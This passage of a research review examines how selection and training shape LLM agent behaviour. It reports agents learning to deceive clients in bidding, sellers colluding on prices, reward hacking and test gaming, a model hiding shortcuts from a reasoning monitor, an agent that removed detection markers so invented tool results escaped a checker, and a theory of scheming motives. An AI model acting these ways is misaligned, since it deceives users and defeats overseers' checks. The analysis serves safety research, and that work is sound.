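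Pilgrim and colleagues also traced each final agent back to one of the twenty founders. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from the same founder. An average of 5.1 founding lineages survived in the accuracy market and 6.7 in the neutral runs. Since chance alone eliminated about two-thirds of the lineages in the neutral runs, losing lineages is not in itself evidence of selection.

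Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) measured mutation bias more directly in *Mutation Without Variation*. They had language models rewrite a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid rewrite, so there was no selection. They varied the wording of the instruction, the starting program and the model. In 87 percent of the chains, more than 93 percent of the rewrites returned to a program structure that the chain had already visited. Some chains ended up alternating between two programs. An older mutation method, which replaces a random branch of the program with a randomly generated one, did not converge like this. A group of agents can therefore settle on the same habit even if it gives them no advantage.

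One of the early experiments on selection among language-model agents, reported in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), had no control for this. Twelve agents played a donor game, in which one member of each pair can give away part of its resources and the other receives twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so generosity could benefit an agent only by improving its reputation. After twelve rounds the richest six survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. This continued for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models. Unlike the arithmetic agents, these agents were given the rules, including the rule about survival.

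Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew much richer through cooperation in three of the five runs, while GPT-4o agents grew slightly poorer in all five. Selection for generosity could explain this difference, but Vallinder and Hughes noticed that Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, and GPT-4o's were often less generous. They acknowledge that they did not rule out a mutation bias, and suggest testing for one by placing new agents in a fixed population. Initial generosity may also have mattered. In the first generation, Claude agents gave away an average of 50 to 54 percent of their resources in the three successful runs, and 44 and 47 percent in the other two.

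### Poor answers that nobody paid for

Accuracy fell in the token market because it was correlated with token use. Across all 1,751 agents in the three conditions, the correlation between average accuracy and average token use was 0.82. It was almost as strong in the neutral runs (0.78), so it comes from the model and not from selection.

Most studies of correlated traits have to separate inherited differences from differences in circumstances. That is easier here because every agent in a run faced the same questions and differed only in its prompt. Luck still adds noise, especially for agents that survived only a few rounds.

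Pilgrim and colleagues hesitate to call this reward hacking, partly because they specified no reward function. But they also compare their design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function, and the payment rule decided which agents survived, whether or not the agents saw it.

The agents that calculated silently gamed the market if it stood for customers who wanted correct answers cheaply, because their balances improved while their work became nearly useless. If it stood for customers who only wanted short replies, the agents delivered them. Either way, this differs from the list-making trick, where the list itself earned the marks. In the token market, agents gained by leaving out their working, which led to errors, but the errors themselves earned nothing extra. An agent that could always multiply five-digit numbers correctly without writing out its working would have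 done just as well.

The experiment tested only one model on one task. Pilgrim and colleagues already knew that written working was linked to accuracy, and they chose the task to demonstrate this. They used five-digit numbers because agents in a pilot got about half the answers right, which left room for accuracy to rise or fall. If the sums had been easy enough to do without working, charging for tokens would probably have done little harm. The result shows that selection can destroy a quality that the selection criterion leaves out, but not how often a valuable quality depends on one that selection penalises.

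### Agents that revise their own instructions

Unlike the arithmetic agents, the agents in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had many opportunities to scheme. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a client's business, and each had a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and deadlines. In one example, a clothing brand wants an online shop built within 14 days for no more than $5,000. One bidder can build it for $3,500 but needs 21 days. The other needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500, so a truthful bid from either would fail one of the client's requirements.

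The client, played by OpenAI's older model GPT-4o, received only the bidders' statements. It was instructed to check whether each bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements, which favours a bidder that promises everything. A second copy of GPT-4o, acting as auditor, compared each statement with the bidder's private profile. After a session, the bidder received the outcome, reviewed what it could have done better and rewrote its own instructions.

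Ying and colleagues compared six models before and after the revision. With no mention of deception in the instructions, GPT-5's win rate rose from 0.06 to 0.48, and its deception density, the share of its turns containing at least one false claim, rose from 0.64 to 0.78. The other five models' win rates rose from 0.02–0.10 to 0.20–0.44, and their deception densities rose by 12 to 20 percentage points.

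At least some of this deception was deliberate. In a smaller test with three models, Ying and colleagues read the agents' reflections and found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro explicitly chose to deceive in 80 percent of turns. However, the instructions in that test permitted deception.

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges spontaneously as an evolutionarily stable strategy. In biology, where the term comes from, strategy A is stable against strategy B if a few individuals that play B cannot spread in a population that plays A. Formally, let E(A, B) be the payoff to an individual that plays A in a population that plays B. Then A is stable against B if E(A, A) > E(B, A), or if E(A, A) = E(B, A) and E(A, B) > E(B, B).

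The bidding experiment does not test this. It had no population in which one strategy could spread at the expense of another, and it did not test how a few honest bidders would fare among deceivers. Ying and colleagues also had each agent revise its instructions only once, to separate the immediate effect of a revision from longer-term drift. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means the experiment cannot show where repeated revisions would settle.

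The six models were already deceptive before any revision, making at least one false claim in 84 to 94 percent of sessions, even without permission to deceive. The revision increased the number of turns that contained lies.

The rise in win rates is also hard to interpret, because some of it may have come from a change in the type of session. The "before" figures match those that Ying and colleagues report for single-turn bidding, in which each bidder makes one proposal, but the revision procedure used sessions of several turns. The two bidders' win rates add up to at most 0.12 in single-turn sessions, compared with 1 in longer debates. The client must therefore usually have chosen neither bidder in the single-turn sessions, although its prompt told it to name a winner.

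But the baseline sessions may have had more than one turn. If each had only one, the share of sessions with a lie would equal the share of turns with a lie, but for GPT-5 the first was 0.94 and the second was 0.64.

Agents advised to win without lying also did fairly well. Gemini agents with this advice won every session on ten of the scenarios, but they still lied in about 40 percent of their turns. They made an average of 5.3 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that revised without guidance. Because few bidders were truthful, the experiment provides little evidence about how a truthful bidder would do.

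Ying and colleagues also report that deceptive strategies carry over better to new situations. Gemini and Qwen agents that had learned to deceive in one scenario won in all nine others, while honesty-guided Qwen agents won 67 percent of the time, a difference of about three scenarios.

Using GPT-4o as both client and auditor is a smaller worry. In a check of 50 sessions, two human experts agreed with its choice of winner 96 percent of the time, and with its judgments about deception nearly as often. Still, all the agents were learning to please a single client with fixed preferences. That client never received the finished website, so it never discovered the lies, and bidders lost no business for lying.

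### Whether deceivers can take over

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) come closer to testing stability. They built agents on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, and assigned each agent one of three characters. Neutral agents tried to maximise their payoff, benevolent agents refrained from exploiting others, and deceptive agents had instructions to mislead.

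Pairs of agents then played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The agents could send each other messages. A random error reversed one move in ten, so a betrayal might be an accident. Deceptive agents broke 84 percent of their promises to cooperate, while neutral agents broke about 1 percent.

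By the payoffs that Tirapongprasert and colleagues report, deception is not evolutionarily stable in this game, but benevolence is stable against it. A benevolent newcomer to a population of deceivers earns 1.68 per round while the deceivers earn 1.45, so benevolence spreads. A deceptive newcomer to a benevolent population dies out because it earns 1.63, less than the residents' 1.90.

When the agents could not send messages, the evidence no longer pointed clearly to one winner. Tirapongprasert and colleagues repeatedly resampled their games to test how firm the conclusions were, and a population of deceivers was stable in 26 percent of the resamples.

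Deception did much better in a second game. Four agents shared a supply of apples, and in each round an agent could either harvest for itself or clean up so that the supply would last. A lone deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 7.13 per round, while each benevolent agent earned 1.38. Without messages, the gap narrowed to 3.76 versus 2.14. A lone benevolent agent among three deceivers earned only 0.79.

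A player in the prisoner's dilemma can stop cooperating with a partner that has cheated it, but the agents that clean up cannot keep free-riders away from the apples. The clients in the bidding experiment had even less protection, because they had no record of which bidders had lied before.

These results are also limited because no agent reproduced. The researchers instead calculated the spread of each character from the payoffs. All the agents also ran on one small model.

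Deception also does less well when others can inspect how an agent works. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had agents write programs to play for them and let each agent read its opponent's program from the previous round. Agents told to deceive tried feints that the others did not, but did not score much higher than their opponents.

### Two sellers with one prompt

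Competing agents can also succeed at the expense of outsiders. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had two GPT-5.2 agents set prices as sellers in a simulated market. Each seller could see its rival's prices but not its rival's costs or profits. After 30 rounds of trading in each of four markets, another language model studied the records and rewrote the sellers' shared prompt to try to raise their combined profit. It did this three times.

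The sellers were already pricing above the competitive level before the first rewrite, and the rewriting did not significantly change their total profit. It did bring each seller's profit closer to what that seller would earn under monopoly pricing (p = 0.0303 after the third rewrite), which Tian reports as more stable collusion. But a single p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence when the analysis covers two measures and several rounds.

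The change is clearer in the rewritten prompts, which instructed a seller to avoid matching its rival's price exactly, to keep a steady discount below that price, and to raise its own price when the rival did. With both sellers following this advice, prices could rise together without any agreement, even though the model rewriting the prompts had instructions not to use them to pass secret messages.

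The prompts served the rewriting model's objective, which was to raise the sellers' profits, so this is a different problem from gaming. The customers would lose, and they had no say in which prompt the sellers used.

### Training on an audience's preferences

Selection can also act on an agent's messages, with the preferred messages used to train the agent. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social-media posts about real news stories. Each model wrote two versions of each text. GPT-4o mini played twenty people with different biographies and chose between the versions as each person, and El and Zou trained the model on the version that the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what the simulated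 people thought of each version.

El and Zou then measured how often the trained model's messages beat the untrained model's, and had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50 percent would mean no improvement.

| Task and type of harmful content | Qwen: win rate | Qwen: harmful share | Llama: win rate | Llama: harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
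| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.91% to 1.27% | 55.9% | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.70% to 7.23% | 54.9% | 5.08% to 6.41% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 53.0% | 26.69% to 29.87% | 54.9% | 23.02% to 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.66% to 4.79% | 52.4% | 7.78% to 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging harm | 57.5% | 1.60% to 1.86% | 52.4% | 0.98% to 1.37% |

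Harmful content increased in nine of the ten cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social-media posts, which fell while the posts became more popular.

Some of the increases are very small in absolute terms. El and Zou evaluated the sales pitches on 1,024 products, so the rise for Llama is about three more misleading pitches. Qwen's increase on social media is much larger, from about 17 to 49 posts containing disinformation per 1,024. The best-known figures, a 6.3 percent increase in sales and a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, appear together in the abstract but come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points in sales raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 percent.

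The gain in persuasiveness also appeared with human judges. When they compared product descriptions from Llama before and after text feedback, they preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, close to the simulated figure. The rise in harmful content was less consistent. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described by traits such as age, sex, education and income instead of by biographies. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric again increased, by an average of 18 and 19 percent respectively. On average, election disinformation did not change and encouragement of harm fell slightly.

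El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, but not with models trained on randomly chosen versions, which would be the equivalent of a neutral control. Fine-tuning a model on its own writing might change its behaviour even when the examples are chosen at random. This possibility is worth taking seriously because misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 40 percent in relative terms while the pitches became hardly any more popular. Real customers might also discourage false claims more than simulated ones do, since they can check facts elsewhere and remember being misled.

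### Selection, revision and training compared

The experiments differ in what changes and in whether anything discards the less successful changes.

| Study | What changes | What happens to less successful changes | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Prompts across twenty agents | Bankruptcy removes them | Random removal |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Strategies across twelve agents | The poorer half disappears each generation | Earlier generations |
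| Ying and colleagues | One agent's own instructions | Nothing, since the agent keeps its revision | The agent before revision |
| Tian | One prompt shared by two sellers | Only a later rewrite can undo them | Sellers without the extra prompt |
| El and Zou | A model's weights | Training leaves out the less popular message | The untrained model |

The bidding experiment has no selection between agents. Each agent has exactly one successor, whether it wins or loses, so the selection term of the Price equation is zero and the mutation term accounts for the whole change. The same is true of the experiment with the shared pricing prompt. Both experiments test what language models do when they have a reason to win and a chance to reconsider, rather than what competition would favour among many agents.

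Revision can be much faster than selection. A bidder that understands why it lost can switch to a more effective lie at once, while silence evolved in the arithmetic populations only after many bankruptcies. However, a reviser makes only changes it thinks will help, so it could miss a strategy like the calculators' silence, which selection favoured without any agent knowing that it helped.

Copying and revision need different neutral controls. For copying, researchers can remove agents at random. For revision, they could give each agent the outcome of another agent's session. If the agents still became just as deceptive, the instruction to reflect on how to win would be the more likely cause.

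Researchers can also make the mutation operator unbiased from the start. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), simulated users copy the choices of more successful peers. An agent's inherited traits are its language model and a general attitude, and each has a 0.25 percent chance of changing to an alternative picked uniformly at random. No language model influences these changes, so they cannot favour one attitude over another. But a random operator cannot interpret what it is changing, and that ability is what makes language-model mutation unusual.

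## Gaming in training and in automated program search

Developers who train models or evolve programs automatically usually use software to score the attempts, because there are too many for people to read. Several developers have found that their scoring software rewarded work that a model or program had not really done. In one training run at Google, a penalty meant to reduce cheating mostly made the model less likely to mention its cheating.

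### How training picks up a trick

Suppose a model in reinforcement learning makes sixteen attempts at fixing a bug. Three fix it, one passes by recognising the test's input and returning the expected answer, and twelve fail. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25. A method like GRPO compares each attempt with its group, so every pass is 0.75 above average and every failure is 0.25 below. Training therefore reinforces the attempt that gamed the test as strongly as it reinforces each real fix.

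If the test is faulty and no correct program can pass it, the three honest fixes fail too. The trick is then the only success, so the average drops to about 0.06 and the trick's advantage rises to 0.94. Training on such a task can reinforce only gaming, and it does so more strongly than usual because success is so rare.

An update may strengthen computations that the model also uses in other tasks, so learning to recognise one test's input may make the model more likely to look for test inputs elsewhere.

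Training can only reinforce what the model tries. If a model uses a trick once in 10,000 attempts, a run of 1,600 attempts has about a 15 percent chance of including it, while a run of a million attempts will include it about a hundred times. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models finish training without certain profitable hacks because they never tried them. If so, a model that is more inventive or trained for longer may find these hacks and learn to use them.

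*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes an exploit at Poolside, which trains coding models. Over one weekend, a model in training improved its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, by 20 percent, to about 64 percent. That would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models. Its scores on other benchmarks hadn't jumped, so the team suspected a hack. They found that the packaged tasks still contained version histories, which can include the change a task asks for.

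A large jump on one test alerted the team, and the exploit was easy to find and fix. If it had added only two points, or had worked on every benchmark, the team could easily have mistaken the gain for progress.

Recent models often cheat on hard tasks. *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found cheating in at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks requiring eight hours or more. Some agents searched for hidden test cases. These were evaluations, so the figure doesn't measure how training changes models. But if a developer trained on successful runs like these, about a sixth of the runs reinforced would involve cheating. The share of all attempts that involve cheating could be much smaller. If cheating succeeds three times as often as honest work, cheating in 6 percent of attempts would produce 16 percent of the successes.

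### Motives that earn the same reward

A scorer responds to what a model does, and models can do the same thing for different reasons. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris developed the behavioural selection model in December 2025 to work out which motives selection by a scorer would favour. They use "motive" to mean a pattern in the model that favours actions expected to lead to some result. This definition is meant for predicting behaviour and doesn't assume that the network contains anything like a human wish.

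Mallen and Shlegeris draw the selection process as a causal graph. In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, a second network that judges the work. The agent's actions affect both. Reward gives the patterns behind those actions more influence, and patterns that still have influence at the end of training affect what the agent does after release. To estimate how well a motive would do, one places its goal on the graph and checks whether pursuing that goal would also cause the motive to be selected.

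Three kinds of motive do as well as possible on this simplified graph. Fitness-seekers want reward itself, or something close to it on the graph, such as influence after release. Schemers want something that influence after release would help bring about, such as long-term power, and they earn reward to get it. The third kind is a kludge, a collection of narrow drives and habits that together happen to earn full reward.

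A model with the motive its developers intend usually scores slightly lower than one motivated by reward. If a task has nine sound tests and one faulty one, a model motivated only to write correct code passes nine, while a model motivated by reward passes all ten. The table shows what a competent model with each motive would probably do.

| Motive | Faulty test in training | Developers offer high reward for a harmful act | After release |
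|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Passes it | Accepts | Probably follows whatever incentives it meets |
| Influence after release | Passes it | Refuses, to protect its chance of release | Acts so as to stay in use |
| Long-term goal of its own | Passes it | Probably refuses, for the same reason | Seeks lasting power |
| Kludge of narrow drives | Passes it if one of the drives covers such tests | Depends on the drives | Depends on the drives, perhaps much as in training |
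| What developers intended | Fails it | Refuses | Does as instructed |

If the tests were flawless, every row could have the same entry in the training column, so a perfect training record would be compatible with any of the five motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes after release, depending on the motive behind it.

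The motive a model ends up with depends on its starting odds as well as on selection. Mallen and Shlegeris compare selection to evidence that updates a prior belief. If a model starts training with odds of 98 to 2 in favour of the intended motive over reward-seeking, and training favours reward-seeking by a factor of 20, the odds become 98 to 40, so the intended motive is still more likely. Real models start from text written by people, and developers can make the intended motive very salient to them, which may give that motive much higher starting odds.

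Very many long-term goals would lead a model to scheme, which makes scheming more likely if training selects among motives more or less at random. But a schemer has to work out each time that pursuing reward serves its goal, and training may favour models that skip this step. A schemer can also mistake a test for a real opportunity and reveal its scheming. Nobody has measured how much each of these factors matters, so the graph is better for ruling out inferences from training scores than for predicting motives.

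In an experiment, researchers at Anthropic found that a model could be motivated to reward hack when coding and still behave as intended in chat. Mallen and Shlegeris use this case, which is close to a kludge, to illustrate a motive that depends on context. Such a motive needs to earn reward only where it is active, so good behaviour in chat is weak evidence of how a model will behave when a program grades its code.

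Developers can give the intended motive a better chance in two ways. They can change what they reward, by repairing tests or by ending training with carefully chosen examples of good behaviour. They can also change the instructions to match what the training rewards, which researchers call inoculation prompting. If the instructions for a coding task tell the model to make the tests pass by any means, a model that special-cases a test is following instructions. Training is then less likely to weaken the model's tendency to follow instructions, even though it still reinforces the hack. Researchers hope the model will behave well later, when its instructions no longer permit hacks.

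Inoculation addresses a problem that better motives alone would not solve. A well-meaning model that gets less reward for refusing to special-case a faulty test might learn that the developers want special-casing, rather than learning to want reward. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that these two outcomes can be tested for, because a model with the false belief should stop special-casing once the developers convince it that they don't want this.

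Developers also select after training, when they test a model and decide whether to release it or train it again. Many unwanted motives have difficulty surviving both stages. A model that games every test for reward will do well in training, but developers may catch it by offering reward for something harmful. The same checks may let through a competent schemer, which has a strong reason to pass them. Developers can also make a check less reliable by repeatedly training on material that resembles it, until the model behaves well mainly in evaluations. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which became more aware of being evaluated.

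The follow-up essay names reflection as the most important thing the selection model leaves out. A capable AI might think about its goals and change them in ways that would be hard to predict from the behaviour that selection favoured. The selection model also fits poorly if early chance events matter a great deal. For example, an AI that developers penalise early for a crude hack may never try a subtle version that would have earned reward.

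### Selection for silence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of cheating. The reasoning is useful for this only if training does not penalise the model for what it writes there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

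According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model used terms related to hacking 61 percent less often over the course of training, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

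The three figures measure different things, so combining them requires an assumption. If the 26 percent rise in suspicious features reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. About 46 of those 126 were silent, compared with about 11 of the original 100. On this assumption, the number of silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while the number that the model openly discussed fell only from about 89 to 80.

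That is a much smaller drop than 61 percent. The model must also have used fewer of the telltale words per shortcut, or mentioned hacking less in attempts where it didn't cheat. A monitor that only counted those words would have shown a large improvement while the cheating got worse.

The penalty had this effect because it recreated the audit problem, with the written reasoning being audited. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.8 on average, a successful shortcut earns 1, and the scorer subtracts 0.5 when the reasoning mentions the shortcut. An open shortcut then earns 0.5, less than honest work, but a silent one still earns 1. Training will move the model away from open shortcuts, partly towards honest work and partly towards silent shortcuts. Once silent shortcuts are common enough to be reinforced regularly, training favours them over both honest work and open shortcuts.

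A weak preference for silent shortcuts at each update could have produced this change. There was roughly one silent shortcut for every eight open ones at the start and about four for every seven by the end, a 4.5-fold rise in the ratio. If each update had favoured silent shortcuts over open ones by 1 percent, about 150 updates would have been enough.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. Both runs involved reinforcement learning, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, caused the decline. However, Google analysed only one small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may be quite different elsewhere.

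The model need not have decided to hide anything. Deliberate concealment is possible in principle, though, because some models can control their written reasoning when asked to. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, scores higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test didn't exist yet.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

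Program search selects among pieces of code instead of adjusting weights. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an extreme version, the Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are infeasible for practical programs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a benchmark score.

Their system starts with one simple coding agent, a fixed language model with code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive can be picked. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its own code. The system tests the copy and adds it to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

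Keeping weaker agents lets the search recover from bad steps. Twice in the ancestry of the best agent, a child scored below its parent, but its descendants later outscored every earlier agent. A search that kept only the top scorer would have dropped those lines.

The original agent solved 20 percent of a selection of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and after 80 rounds the best agent solved 50 percent. A separate search raised the score on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The language model stayed the same within each search, so the gains came from better tools and routines. For example, one agent learned to replace a single passage in a file, whereas the original had to overwrite the whole file.

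The scores used to select agents in the Polyglot search were mildly misleading. The winner solved 38 percent of the 50 tasks used to compare agents, but only 30.7 percent of the full benchmark. The original agent scored about the same on both. With only 50 tasks, luck typically moves a score by six or seven percentage points, and a search that picks the highest of many scores tends to pick a lucky one, which can explain the gap without any cheating. A developer who reported the search score would still have overstated the gain by more than 7 points.

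Zhang and colleagues also tested each winner on the other benchmark. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself, which is good evidence that most of its gain was real skill. The evidence is weaker in the other direction. The agent evolved on Polyglot reached 24.5 percent on SWE-bench, up from 20, a gain of 4.5 points compared with 30 from searching on SWE-bench directly. It may simply have specialised, because Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing one file and SWE-bench tasks can require edits to several.

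One comparison comes close to a neutral control, because it had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, whatever its score. The full system did better, so the language model's habit of adding sensible features doesn't explain all of the improvement. But this comparison removed both selection by score and the branching archive. Testing an archive with parents drawn at random would separate their effects.

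### The variant that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues then changed the system's goal to stopping agents from making up tool use. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a command and its result as plain text without running anything. In one log, the model reported that six tests had passed although it had never run them.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers into the log whenever it really used a tool. A model that imitated the log would copy the markers into its own text, where a checking program looked for them. An agent could earn up to 1 point on a task for showing no such imitation, and up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model. Each agent's score was its average over three tasks.

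After 150 rounds, the second-best agent, number 96, had a score of 1.67. It dealt with invented tool results partly by deleting them from its output. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. Its parent had removed the code that added the markers the checker looked for, despite an instruction not to change them. With no markers to copy, the model could go on inventing tool results without the checker detecting them.

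A one-point difference on a single task would account for the whole gap between the two agents. The search could not detect that the lower-scoring agent had the better solution. If an agent's chance of becoming a parent were exactly proportional to its score, agent 114's chance would be 20 percent higher than agent 96's, other things being equal.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking program from the agents while the agents modified themselves, and report that gaming was more frequent when the program was visible. Hiding it couldn't prevent this exploit, because the checker relied on evidence that the agents' own code produced. The researchers found the exploit by examining more than the score. The archive records every change, and anyone who reads this one can see what happened.

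Successors have scored considerably higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists one that reached 78.3 percent on a 60-task selection from SWE-bench and 93.3 percent on Polyglot. That system used a newer language model, so its scores don't show how much the search itself has improved.

Two changes in how the successors select matter more here. One system judges an agent by its descendants' results, which comes close to estimating a lineage's long-run success in Harris's model. Another, AIDE², keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. That should stop agents from fitting themselves to examples they have seen, but agent 114 would still have passed a hidden evaluation that depended on the agent's own log.

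### Fast programs that skipped the work

Speed seems easy to score because a computer can time a program exactly. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for writing kernels, small programs that carry out operations on a graphics processor. The company claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions in PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks.

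Outsiders could not reproduce the performance gains Sakana AI claimed. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company then admitted its system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code". In some cases, the exploit let a kernel avoid the correctness check, so it could run faster by doing less of the required work.

Sakana's researchers revised the system and examined the benchmark they had used to test it. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran their search on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the standard test for kernels written by language models. The average speedup was 3.13-fold, but it fell to 1.49-fold when they left out the tasks with exploitable flaws.

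A few extreme scores can produce a difference of that size. Some of the cheating kernels appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster than the originals. If the average is a simple mean over 200 tasks, replacing one honest 1.5-fold speedup with a fake 100-fold one raises it by about 0.5. Four such kernels would then more than account for the difference. This is the long-tailed error that El-Mhamdi and Hoang identified as the most dangerous kind.

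Many of these exploits required no tampering. METR had already found about 40 problematic tasks in the benchmark. In some, the correct outputs were so small that rounding errors could dominate them. If a checker accepts errors up to 0.00001 and every correct answer is smaller than that, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass. Each task also used only one configuration of inputs, so a kernel could be wrong on all the others without being penalised.

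Once a kernel containing an exploit passes the check, the design of the search helps the exploit spread. In each round, the system shows language models up to five earlier kernels that the checker has accepted, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asks for better ones. An undetected cheat is likely to appear fastest and so come last in the list, where it serves as the best example. The models can then reuse its trick from the prompt without copying its code.

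Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark that varies the starting values and inputs and measures running time in several ways. On this benchmark the best kernels ran up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch's, a useful gain but far below 100 times. Some still fitted the scorer too closely. The search timed kernels on inputs of only one shape, and for two of the simpler operations the selected kernels lost their advantage on other shapes. Calling this gaming would be an exaggeration, because the kernels gave correct results and remained useful for inputs of the original shape.

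The revised system also uses language models to screen each kernel before testing it on a processor. In sets of 30 kernels, these screeners classified between 73 and 82 percent correctly, depending on the type of error. With screening, the share of valid kernels rose from 55–70 percent to 80–85 percent on forward operations, the simpler half of the tasks. Screening saves a lot of computing time but offers modest protection against gaming, since the models check for ordinary mistakes in compiling, memory use and arithmetic.

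Later kernel systems have changed the score or limited what the agents can touch. *CUDA Agent* (2026), which trains a model with reinforcement learning, notes the hacking in Sakana's work and replaces raw speedup with a reward of −1, 1, 2 or 3, depending on correctness and performance. A fake 100-fold speedup can earn no more than a genuine kernel in the top class, so a single outlier no longer dominates, but a kernel that fools the correctness check can still earn the full 3.

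*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) lets its agents edit only the kernel, and keeps the test program, data and reference answers fixed. This rule would prevent Agent 114's trick if the markers were part of the fixed code. It would not prevent the zero-returning kernel, because that kernel never alters the test program.

NIST, the US standards institute, notes that an automatic scorer must capture what the evaluator intended and also withstand attempts to subvert it, and that the second is especially hard when agents can write and run code. In a number-sorting task, for example, a scorer that checks only whether the list is in order fails the first requirement, because it will accept an empty list. Adding a check that the list contains the original numbers closes that loophole completely. For most software, nobody can write such a complete check, so the scorer has to rely on a sample of cases.

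### Telling strategy from selection

A cheating agent may have worked out how to fool the scorer, or it may have inherited a change that happened to do so. Agent 114 is hard to classify. The change seems, at the least, to have violated the instruction to leave the markers alone. But the checking program was hidden, and comments in the new code describe a switch to a more structured log format, so the language model may have been tidying the logs rather than trying to fool the scorer. In either case, the search would have given the agent a perfect score.

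Other cases look much more strategic. METR cites an Anthropic system card describing an agent that considered how a human reviewer would see its work while widening a confidence interval to make a cheated solution "look plausible". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents involved in a July incident were trying to learn how they were scored. An agent can do such things on its first attempt at a task, before any selection among attempts.

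Earlier training may still have made strategies like these more common, but that claim needs separate evidence. The most direct test is to give the same exploitable tasks to versions of a model saved before, during and after training. If the first version already cheats as often as the last, training on those tasks did not cause the cheating. If cheating rises, developers can train another copy of the first version with the exploit closed, so that cheating earns no reward, and then test it on the original tasks. If cheating rose in the original run but not in this one, that would be evidence that rewarding it caused the rise.

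Program search allows a cleaner test because researchers can see and change what each new program inherits. They could run a search like Sakana's twice, once as designed and once with the example kernels chosen at random from all those that passed the check. The language models would produce some cheats in both runs. If cheating became more common only when the fastest kernels served as examples, selection for speed would be spreading it. If cheating was equally common in the first and last rounds, the cheats would be coming from the language models, and changing how the search picks its examples would do little to reduce them.

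## User approval and leaderboards as selectors of deployed models

Once a chatbot is in use, its users do much of the scoring. Companies test several versions, keep the one users prefer and retire the rest. Votes on public leaderboards also influence the choice. In April 2025, this kind of selection led OpenAI to release a version of ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days.

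### How an update reaches everyone

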